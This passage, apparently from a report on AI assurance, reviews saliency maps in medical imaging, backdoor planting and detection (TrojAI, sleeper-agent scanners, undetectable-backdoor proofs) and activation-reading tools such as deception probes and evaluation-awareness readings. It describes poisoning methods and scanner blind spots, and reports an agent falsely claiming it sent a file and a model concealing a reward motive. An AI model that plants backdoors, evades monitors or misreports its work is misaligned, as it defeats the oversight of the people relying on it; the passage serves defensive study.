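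Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a poor match is due to the network or the map. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a metal token, a faithful map should highlight the token and would score badly, while a method that always highlighted the lungs would score well. In *Interpretability evaluation*, Ward therefore asks separately whether an explanation satisfies its users and whether it is faithful to the model.

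Measures of faithfulness can also conflict with visual judgments of the maps. One such measure reveals the image piece by piece, starting with the parts the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the network's score recovers. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a 2024 comparison, found that on chest X-rays Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on this measure and a random selection of pixels scored 0.683. Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused than those of methods that scored higher, and the paper advises caution about the measure. Without an agreed correct map to compare against, it is unclear whether the measure or the visual judgment is wrong.

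### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues knew where their images came from and had already seen the detector fail in Spain. A hospital assessing a supplier's network may have neither advantage. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting the shortcuts themselves. In one case they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a prepubertal child and trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as faulty if adding the planted feature to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class paired with that feature, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

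When the researchers knew which feature to look for and had images containing it, the maps revealed visible features such as the tag. The maps were less effective at revealing a blurred background. When the researchers had only ordinary images, the maps of faulty and normal networks were too similar for them to identify the faulty ones reliably. The maps also produced false positives by highlighting the tag for networks that did not rely on it.

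In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, said whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. None of the three kinds of explanation helped participants who had not been warned about a possible shortcut. Only one kind helped those who had been warned, and only when the shortcut was visible. That kind measures how much the classifier's answer depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

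The 2022 paper *Explainer Divergence Scores* proposes a different way to compare explanations of faulty and normal networks. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, though a person would still have to notice the signs.

### Whether clinicians notice

The largest test of that question here is a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. It involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They used patients' symptoms, test results and X-rays to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from a model the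 researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see saliency maps as well.

| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with maps | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the maps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (95% range −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

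One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the model's maps as highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, outside the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice the faults. The study was an online survey with fairly young participants, so clinicians on a ward might behave differently, although they would also have less time.

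More recent evidence gives little reason to expect more from saliency maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people, none of them clinicians, preferred altered images that show what would have changed the AI's answer. They also reported more understanding and trust, though more trust is an advantage only if the model is trustworthy.

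The same techniques can score the words in a patient's notes instead of the pixels in a scan. Adebayo and colleagues cite work on text models in which the techniques' success depended on the task, the shortcut and the data. A clinical language model can also write out reasons for its advice, but these are outputs, so reading them is not inspecting the model. Checking the reasons against the model's internal activations is a different method with its own clinical studies.

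### Readable models or stronger validation

Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to rely on models that people can read directly instead of on such explanations. An explanation that always matched a network would be as complicated as the network and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. If one explanation in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, users can't rely on the other nine either. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain an error. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and number of past crimes are just as accurate.

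She also proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for such decisions unless they have proved that no readable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this proposal and predicts that few black boxes would meet the requirement.

The proposal is strongest for data in which each column has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure, whereas a single pixel in an image has none. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some readable structure into them without losing accuracy. However, it is nearly impossible to prove that no readable alternative exists, so for images and free text her rule would mostly ban unreadable models rather than test whether they are needed.

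Readable models may not make their users more careful, either. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on health, points to an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when a model showed its formula than when it showed nothing. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a seminar she gave in 2020, she worries that explanations make doctors trust wrong advice. She thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to fail, for instance because it learned from a different population. In 2021 she and her colleagues argued for relying on validation rather than explanations. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, takes a similar approach. Its seven questions include which patients the developers studied, what they compared the tool with and who bears the consequences of its errors, but none is about how the model works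 inside.

Zech's results support this view, since testing in Indiana exposed the problem without any map. But DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts also work in new hospitals. Their detector used the patient's position, which also differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data, so even the half of its performance that carried over was partly spurious. Testing within one hospital can be just as misleading. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department on all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different makers and had different pneumonia rates. The researchers noticed the visible differences only when they inspected the images by hand.

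In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares explanation, reliance on proven accuracy, and readable design, and judges readable design the most promising for medicine. The practical disagreement is smaller for a hospital that has to decide about an existing network. Ghassemi supports using explanations to audit models for flaws and biases, as DeGrave and colleagues did. She objects to relying on a busy doctor to do this for each patient, and the Jabbour study supports her objection. Whether regulators of medical devices should require explanations is a separate question.

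An alarming map should change the hospital auditor's estimate much more than a tidy one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the X-ray network relies on a shortcut, and that maps look alarming for 20% of networks that do and 5% of those that don't. Alarming maps would raise the chance to 50%, which easily justifies editing some images to check for a shortcut, while tidy maps would lower it only to about 17%. These rates are invented, but the hospital could measure real ones. It could ask the supplier to train copies of the network with planted shortcuts, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and count how often auditors who don't know about the shortcuts find them from the maps.

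## Searching a model for planted triggers

A saliency map can expose a shortcut only in the image it explains, and a buyer worried about a planted trigger may have no image that contains it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. One of its articles, *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, describes a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker could train it to label anyone with a military patch as a civilian. An army that bought this classifier would get good results in every test where nobody wore the patch.

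*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes several ways to plant such a backdoor. The most common is to poison the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the wrong answer. In some attacks, one poisoned example in 20,000 was enough. An attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly, and one editing method needed only 15 samples and their poisoned copies. An attacker can also download a popular public model, plant a backdoor in it and upload it again under a similar name. The buyer often receives the weights without the training data, so a scanner has to work from the finished model alone.

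### Working backwards to the trigger

One family of scanners, called trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier *f*, the scanner takes some clean images and solves the same problem for each class *k*:

find the smallest change *t* such that *f*(*x* + *t*) = *k* for nearly every image *x*

The search starts with a random change to an image and uses gradients to adjust it step by step toward the smallest change that makes the network choose a given class. Suppose a traffic-sign network has 40 classes. For 39 of them, the smallest change that works might cover a fifth of the image, while for "speed limit 80" a patch covering 1% is enough. This outlier suggests that someone trained the network to respond to a small patch. The auditor can then add the patch to new images and see the answers change. Anyone with the model can reproduce this evidence.

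The search is slow when there are many possibilities. For models that locate several objects in one picture, older scanners took about 50 hours per model, while one trial allowed ten minutes. Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early. Trigger inversion can also miss a trigger that varies or looks like ordinary data, because the method relies on the trigger being small and consistent.

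### Signs of tampering in the weights

The other family, weight analysis, examines a model's weights without running it. Its developers collect many models known to be clean or poisoned, and summarise each layer's weights in numbers such as the largest value, the mean and the spread. They then train an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups. This can work partly because a backdoored network must assign almost any input containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. In many networks, this makes the sum of the final-layer weights for that class unusually large.

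The arbitrary order of neurons within a layer complicates comparing models by their weights. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Sorting the weights by size before comparing models removes this difference. On small networks that classify handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC for ranking poisoned models above clean ones from 0.54, close to guessing, to 0.87.

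Weight analysis is usually fast. In most of its trials, one detector processed all the models in 9 to 50 minutes. But weight analysis gives the buyer only a score, with no trigger to demonstrate, and it needs a collection of similar models with known labels. A hospital buying one unusual network is unlikely to have one.

### The TrojAI trials

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, is the largest direct trial of inspection as a way to accept or reject models. Research teams built detectors, and NIST tested them in a series of rounds. The testers built 19,264 models in all, about half of them with a backdoor. The models classified images, located objects, analysed text, steered simulated agents and detected malware, and the last rounds used language models with up to 9 billion weights.

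The testers trained models from scratch whenever they could afford to, because if they had made every model by modifying the same original, a detector could have subtracted the original's weights and examined only the changes. Language models cost too much to train from scratch, so the testers had to accept this weakness for them.

In the first round, each team received 1,000 labelled models to develop its detector, while NIST kept 200 others hidden. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran without an internet connection. Each detector had to output a probability that each hidden model contained a backdoor. Later rounds supplied fewer labelled models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned, because a real buyer would have few.

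NIST at first scored the detectors by cross-entropy, which is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. If a model is clean, the penalty is 0.69 for giving it a backdoor probability of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 6.9 for 0.999. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent much of their time adjusting the probabilities instead of improving detection. The programme later switched to AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

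The table compares a strong detector from each family in the later rounds. In the 2020 and 2021 rounds, the best trigger-inversion detectors had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95.

| Round | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion or a related method (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
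| Simulated agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds show how much the results depend on which models are tested. The first round used two network designs and one dataset, which suited detectors that learn from labelled models. The second used more designs and several datasets, and the weight-analysis result fell from 0.96 to 0.75.

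### How far the scores carry over

A buyer with one model has nothing to rank it against, so they need to know the scanner's detection rate and false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on the share of models that are poisoned. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of poisoned models and 10% of clean ones. In a trial where half the models are poisoned, 90% of its alarms are correct. But if the defence ministry in the earlier example puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%, an alarm raises that chance to only about 8%. That justifies inspecting the model further, but not accusing the supplier.

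False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. A clean network can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that behaves much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans", and an attacker who discovers one can use it. A false alarm of this kind may therefore alert the buyer to a real weakness, even though nobody sabotaged the model.

Detectors also became too specialised. NIST reran submissions from three image-classification rounds on the other rounds' models, and several that had done well in their own round did poorly elsewhere. Some teams' later detectors did better on other rounds' models. Detectors remained very sensitive to details such as how fast the poisoned model had learned during training. Backdoors were harder to find by weight analysis in larger models, probably because larger models have more spare capacity in which to hide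 a backdoor.

The perfect scores on language models call for particular caution because that round had only 12 test models. If six were poisoned and a scanner caught all six, its true detection rate could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. The testers also included only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When they gave four perfect-scoring detectors models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A trigger that works half the time may be enough for an attacker who can use it repeatedly. In an earlier round on question answering, however, less reliable triggers lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

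Reese and colleagues conclude that the tools can help secure AI systems but no single safeguard is enough. They recommend having a dedicated team or certification body test systems before critical use, checking where the data and model came from, filtering inputs, and monitoring systems after release. They are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they consider traditional detection methods obsolete. The programme did not cover the largest models or AI agents built on them.

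### Scanners for language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because the scanner cannot adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel, and the number of possible phrases is enormous. BAIT, the Purdue team's scanner in TrojAI, therefore looks for the attacker's intended output. It tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a reply and checks whether the following words become almost certain across many ordinary prompts. A backdoored model that has learned a fixed reply tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger.

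In tests that included TrojAI models and others the team had built, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods. It needs output probabilities but not the weights, so the team could also run it on three commercial models. The poisoned models all had fixed target sentences, mostly of 5 to 20 words. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code has no fixed target sentence for BAIT to find.

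Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), covers some of those cases. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner makes the model produce text without a prompt, collects phrases that recur and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger changes the model's output probabilities and attention pattern in characteristic ways. The user does not need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance.

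Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. According to the same paper, the scanner focuses on fixed triggers and may miss one that varies or depends on context.

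A test with a topic-based trigger supports the warning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested only the scanner's first step, but the later steps can't identify a trigger that doesn't appear in those texts.

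Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful behaviour, which a buyer rarely would, and searched the model's internals for the circumstances that cause it, such as a prompt stating that the year is 2028. They recovered such triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Monitoring a model's activations with a probe during use may instead reveal that a backdoor is active, without identifying its trigger.

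Scanning for backdoors also does not replace ordinary security checks. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, an attacker can hide malware in a model's files so that it runs as soon as someone loads them. Malware scanners look for that code, but they do not detect behaviour the model has learned.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

All of these scanners depend on traces the attacker failed to hide. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can sometimes leave no usable trace. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to work out how to change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

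A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient program can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For any such program *D*:

Pr(*D* flags a backdoored model) − Pr(*D* flags an honest model) ≤ ε

Here ε is negligible in practice. The two probabilities are the scanner's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. If a scanner flagged 90% of models with such a backdoor, it would also flag about 90% of models without one. A clean result would therefore leave the ministry's estimate at 1%.

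The theorem has several versions, which differ in what the inspector may see and what the attacker controls.

| Version | Inspector's access | Attacker's control | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can query the model but not read its weights | Can alter a finished model | Any classifier | Nobody can forge a secure digital signature |
| White-box, random Fourier features | Weights, training data and the random numbers used in training | Only the choice of those random numbers | Classifiers trained by one specific method | Certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard |
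| White-box, random ReLU networks | The same | The same | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs | Finding a certain pattern hidden in random data is hard |

In the black-box version, an inspector who can query both the original and the altered model cannot find an input on which they differ. An inspector who reads the weights might find one, since the guarantee does not cover that case. The white-box guarantees are stronger but cover far fewer models. They apply when the supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing numbers that should be random. Even an inspector who sees everything cannot detect this cheating.

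Nobody has proved the cryptographic assumptions, although security systems rely on similar ones. The white-box results cover simple networks, not the large models that most buyers are considering. Most attackers will also use cruder methods that leave traces, so scanning can still be useful. But the theorem means that, in general, buyers can't conclude that a model has no backdoor because a thorough inspection found none.

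An attacker's position in the supply chain affects how well they can hide a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The model must then use those examples to learn the rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, and both did no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

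This result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, and it assumes the defender already has examples of triggers. It does not apply to a supplier who can write to the weights or choose the random numbers. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues as an example of a secret key placed directly in the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who cannot find a backdoor might still disable it by training the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their black-box backdoors can survive this. They left the question open for their white-box backdoors. Adding random noise to every input can also stop a trigger from working, if the buyer knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input. However, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it, and too much noise ruins the model's ordinary answers.

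A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), offers a guarantee for some tasks. Its method uses a property of the true answers rather than of the model. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, and the buyer fears that 7 is a trigger. The buyer picks a random number such as 12, asks the model about 7 + 12 = 19 and about 12, and subtracts the second answer from the first to get 57 − 36 = 21. If the random number comes from a large enough range, each question on its own looks random and will almost never contain the trigger. The buyer does not need access to the weights.

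This method needs a known mathematical relationship between the right answers to different questions. There is no such relationship for X-rays or medication orders, so the hospital could not use it for either of its models.

Practical methods without guarantees have mixed results. TrojAI scored each method by multiplying the share of the attack's success it removed by the share of normal performance it kept. The best methods scored above 0.9 on image classifiers, but the best score in one language-model round was 0.52. Reese and colleagues say defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. They also cite experiments on language models in which safety training failed to remove a backdoor and sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

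### What records can establish

Since a scan cannot rule out every backdoor, the buyer needs evidence about who had the opportunity to plant one. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's medication checker keeps a record of the training data, the training program and everyone who could change either. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that changes if any weight does. The hospital can compute the fingerprint of its copy to confirm that nobody altered the model during delivery. Together, the record and fingerprint provide evidence of who could have changed the model, which a scan of the weights cannot provide, and this evidence is useful even if a backdoor is undetectable.

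The fingerprint does not protect the hospital from the supplier itself, so someone independent would have to check the training. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways a supplier could prove that it ran the agreed program correctly. Because their white-box attack requires tampering only with the random numbers used in training, the buyer would have to supply those numbers or verify how the supplier generated them. Such proofs require much more computing than the training alone. They also work only when the buyer can specify the training program, but most buyers pay the supplier for its expertise in designing one.

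Records of the data have gaps too. IARPA (2024) notes that developers increasingly rely on huge public datasets that are impractical to secure, and that many build on models others have published. In that case, complete records of the supplier's own work would cover only the last stage of the model's history. Even an honestly kept record may list a web page that nobody realised was poisoned. Reese and colleagues add the risk of insiders with legitimate access, whose changes could look like normal work.

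Records and scans are therefore most useful together. If the records rule out tampering with the weights and the random numbers, poisoned data is the main remaining way to plant a backdoor, and most scanners were designed to find backdoors planted that way. If the checker began as a known public model, the auditor can also use the records to identify which original to subtract. The hospital could then claim that only named people could have altered the model, and that a scanner with a measured detection rate for fixed trigger phrases found none. For a model of unknown origin, the hospital could make only the second claim, and should limit what the model is allowed to do in case it has a backdoor.

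## Reading a language model's internal activations

Analysts can scan a model's weights before anyone uses the model. They can also read the activations that a language model computes while it processes a particular text, which may contain information that the output leaves out. Activations are hard to interpret because there are so many numbers and none has a label. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each layer produces 3,584 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 100 million numbers.

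| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations for a text | A score for one property chosen in advance |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations for one token | A short list of active components, which someone then has to name |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question in words | An answer in words |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Activations for one token | A description in words |
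| Steering | A change to the activations | The model's altered output |

### Linear probes

To build a deception probe, researchers collect texts labelled as honest or deceptive, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* that separate the two groups. For a token with activations *h*, the score is:

score = *w* · *h* + *b* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

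A single neuron computes the same sum. The analyst combines the token scores into one score for the whole text and raises an alarm if that score exceeds a threshold. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), for example, averages the scores of all the tokens in a response. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but causes more false alarms.

The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the probes on simple material, such as role-play, and tested them on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in situations such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The false-alarm rate was measured on chats unrelated to deception,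 so it doesn't show how often the probe would flag an honest answer about insider trading.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used less artificial cases, giving AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and putting obstacles in their way. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the file was unreadable. The agent created a text file with the original filename, sent it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. The researchers trained a probe to detect such false reports and tested it on 37 deceptive and 295 other transcripts from Google's Gemini models.

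| False-alarm rate per turn | Deceptive transcripts caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

The probe's AUC for ranking deceptive transcripts above honest ones was 0.979, but at the strictest setting the probe missed four out of five deceptive cases. A decision maker who saw only the AUC would not know this. The false-alarm rates are per turn, and a transcript has many turns, so the share of honest transcripts with at least one false alarm may be higher.

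Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a different, open model and probed that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The result shows that a second model's activations can reveal a false report in a transcript, but it provides little evidence about whether a probe can detect deception that leaves no trace in the text.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer runs a probe on a million transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe catches 95% of the deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

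| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, or fewer than one in 100. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. To show that the rate was that low, the developer would have to test about 32,000 innocent transcripts without a false alarm, by the 3/*n* rule.

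The probe is still useful in this example because it narrows the search from a million transcripts to about 10,000. If a second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the probe's, running it on those 10,000 would leave about 90 deceptive and 100 innocent transcripts. A second probe trained on the same examples would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so the second check should use a different method.

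Google DeepMind researchers tested a combination of a probe and a language model for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations, and theirs cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads each request. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to a language model, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide.

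### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the property that its builders chose. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the activations into components without anyone naming them first. It turns a token's activations *h* into component strengths *f*, then uses those to rebuild the activations as *ĥ*:

*f* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Vf* + *c*

Training adjusts the tables *W* and *V* and the constants *b* and *c* to make this total as small as possible:

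‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many components at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) measured reconstruction error in two existing autoencoders. One, for Google's Gemma 3 4B, typically had 57 active components per token and an error of about 14% of the size of the original activations. The other, for a Qwen model, had an error of about 34%. An analyst who reads only the components will miss whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

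Each component also needs a label. An analyst, or more often another language model, reads the texts that activate the component most strongly and proposes one, such as "drug doses". Researchers can test the label by checking whether it predicts where else the component will be active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this test can't distinguish a label that describes what the component does from one that describes something correlated with it.

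Sparse autoencoders have done poorly on practical tasks. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that detectors built on them were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful intent in users' requests, particularly for unfamiliar kinds of request. The team then made this research a lower priority. A developer who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it is probably better off training a probe. Sparse autoencoders remain more useful than probes for suggesting what to look for.

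### Models that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. They give it a prompt with several placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add one of the recorded activation lists *v* to the oracle's own activations *h*, after scaling it to the same size:

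*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

Researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions and about the words just before or after a passage. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

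These are real improvements, but an oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little information, and its training did not teach it to express uncertainty. An auditor who did not know the secret word could not tell which 21% of the answers were correct and which 79% were wrong. The wording of the question matters too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that simple rewording changed their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

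*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also reach a correct answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and relying on that, in which case the auditor could simply have read the text. The same paper found that extra training on narrow tasks did not make oracles better than simple linear probes.

Natural-language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need no question. They consist of two modified copies of the model. The first takes the activations for one token and produces a description of up to a few hundred words. The second sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Researchers measure the accuracy as:

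1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activations)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and many contain false details. For a couplet about a man and a carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more often true when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. An analyst can check claims about the text by reading it, but has no comparable way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

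The application most relevant to approval is detecting evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description for each token. They counted a response as aware if any of its 50 descriptions suggested that the model recognised a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of responses were aware in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never mentioned a test there. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations.

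Nobody can calculate how often the readings detect that the model has recognised a test, because nobody knows when it really has. The researchers instead checked whether the readings changed as they should when the prompts of 11 tests were rewritten to look more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same in all 11. This supports using the readings to compare one test with another, but not to estimate how often the model recognises a test. In a test involving blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the readings detected it, apparently because the 50 tokens used for the readings often didn't include the relevant passage.

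*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests descriptions of a model's activations on tasks with known answers. In one task, a small Qwen model had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays, so the descriptions brought out information that the model could not otherwise report. Rewarding true claims in a short final stage of training substantially reduced false claims, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague.

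They also found that better reconstruction does not always make the descriptions more useful. All their scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. By round 500, the reconstructions were still improving, but two scores had fallen, those for identifying the period of a historical text and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer. The descriptions may have dropped information that mattered to an auditor in favour of details that helped to rebuild the activations.

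### Steering

Steering tests whether something in the activations affects the output. The researcher chooses a direction *v*, often by subtracting the average activations for texts without a property from the average for texts with it, and adds it while the model runs:

*h* → *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the property. If the output changes as expected and a random direction of the same size does not have the same effect, the tested direction probably influences the behaviour.

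Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the carrot couplet, which Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and used the difference as *v*. When they applied *v* strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the attempts changed the rhyme as intended. This supports the claim that the model had planned the rhyme, but the failures suggest that *v* captured only part of the plan.

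In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that increased odd answers more than a random direction did.

Steering is less convincing as a way to repair a model. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than methods based on the models' internals. A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour should usually try prompting or further training first.

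### A label that stands for something else

An assurance case needs claims about how a model will behave in use, and a reading of the model's activations falls short of such a claim in four ways. First, the label used in training may not match the property of interest. Researchers cannot directly check whether a model intended to deceive, so they train probes on examples they can produce, such as lies told on instruction. But a model that plays a liar in a story says false things without deceiving anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) retests Apollo's probes alongside others and reports failures on role-play and reliance on spurious cues.

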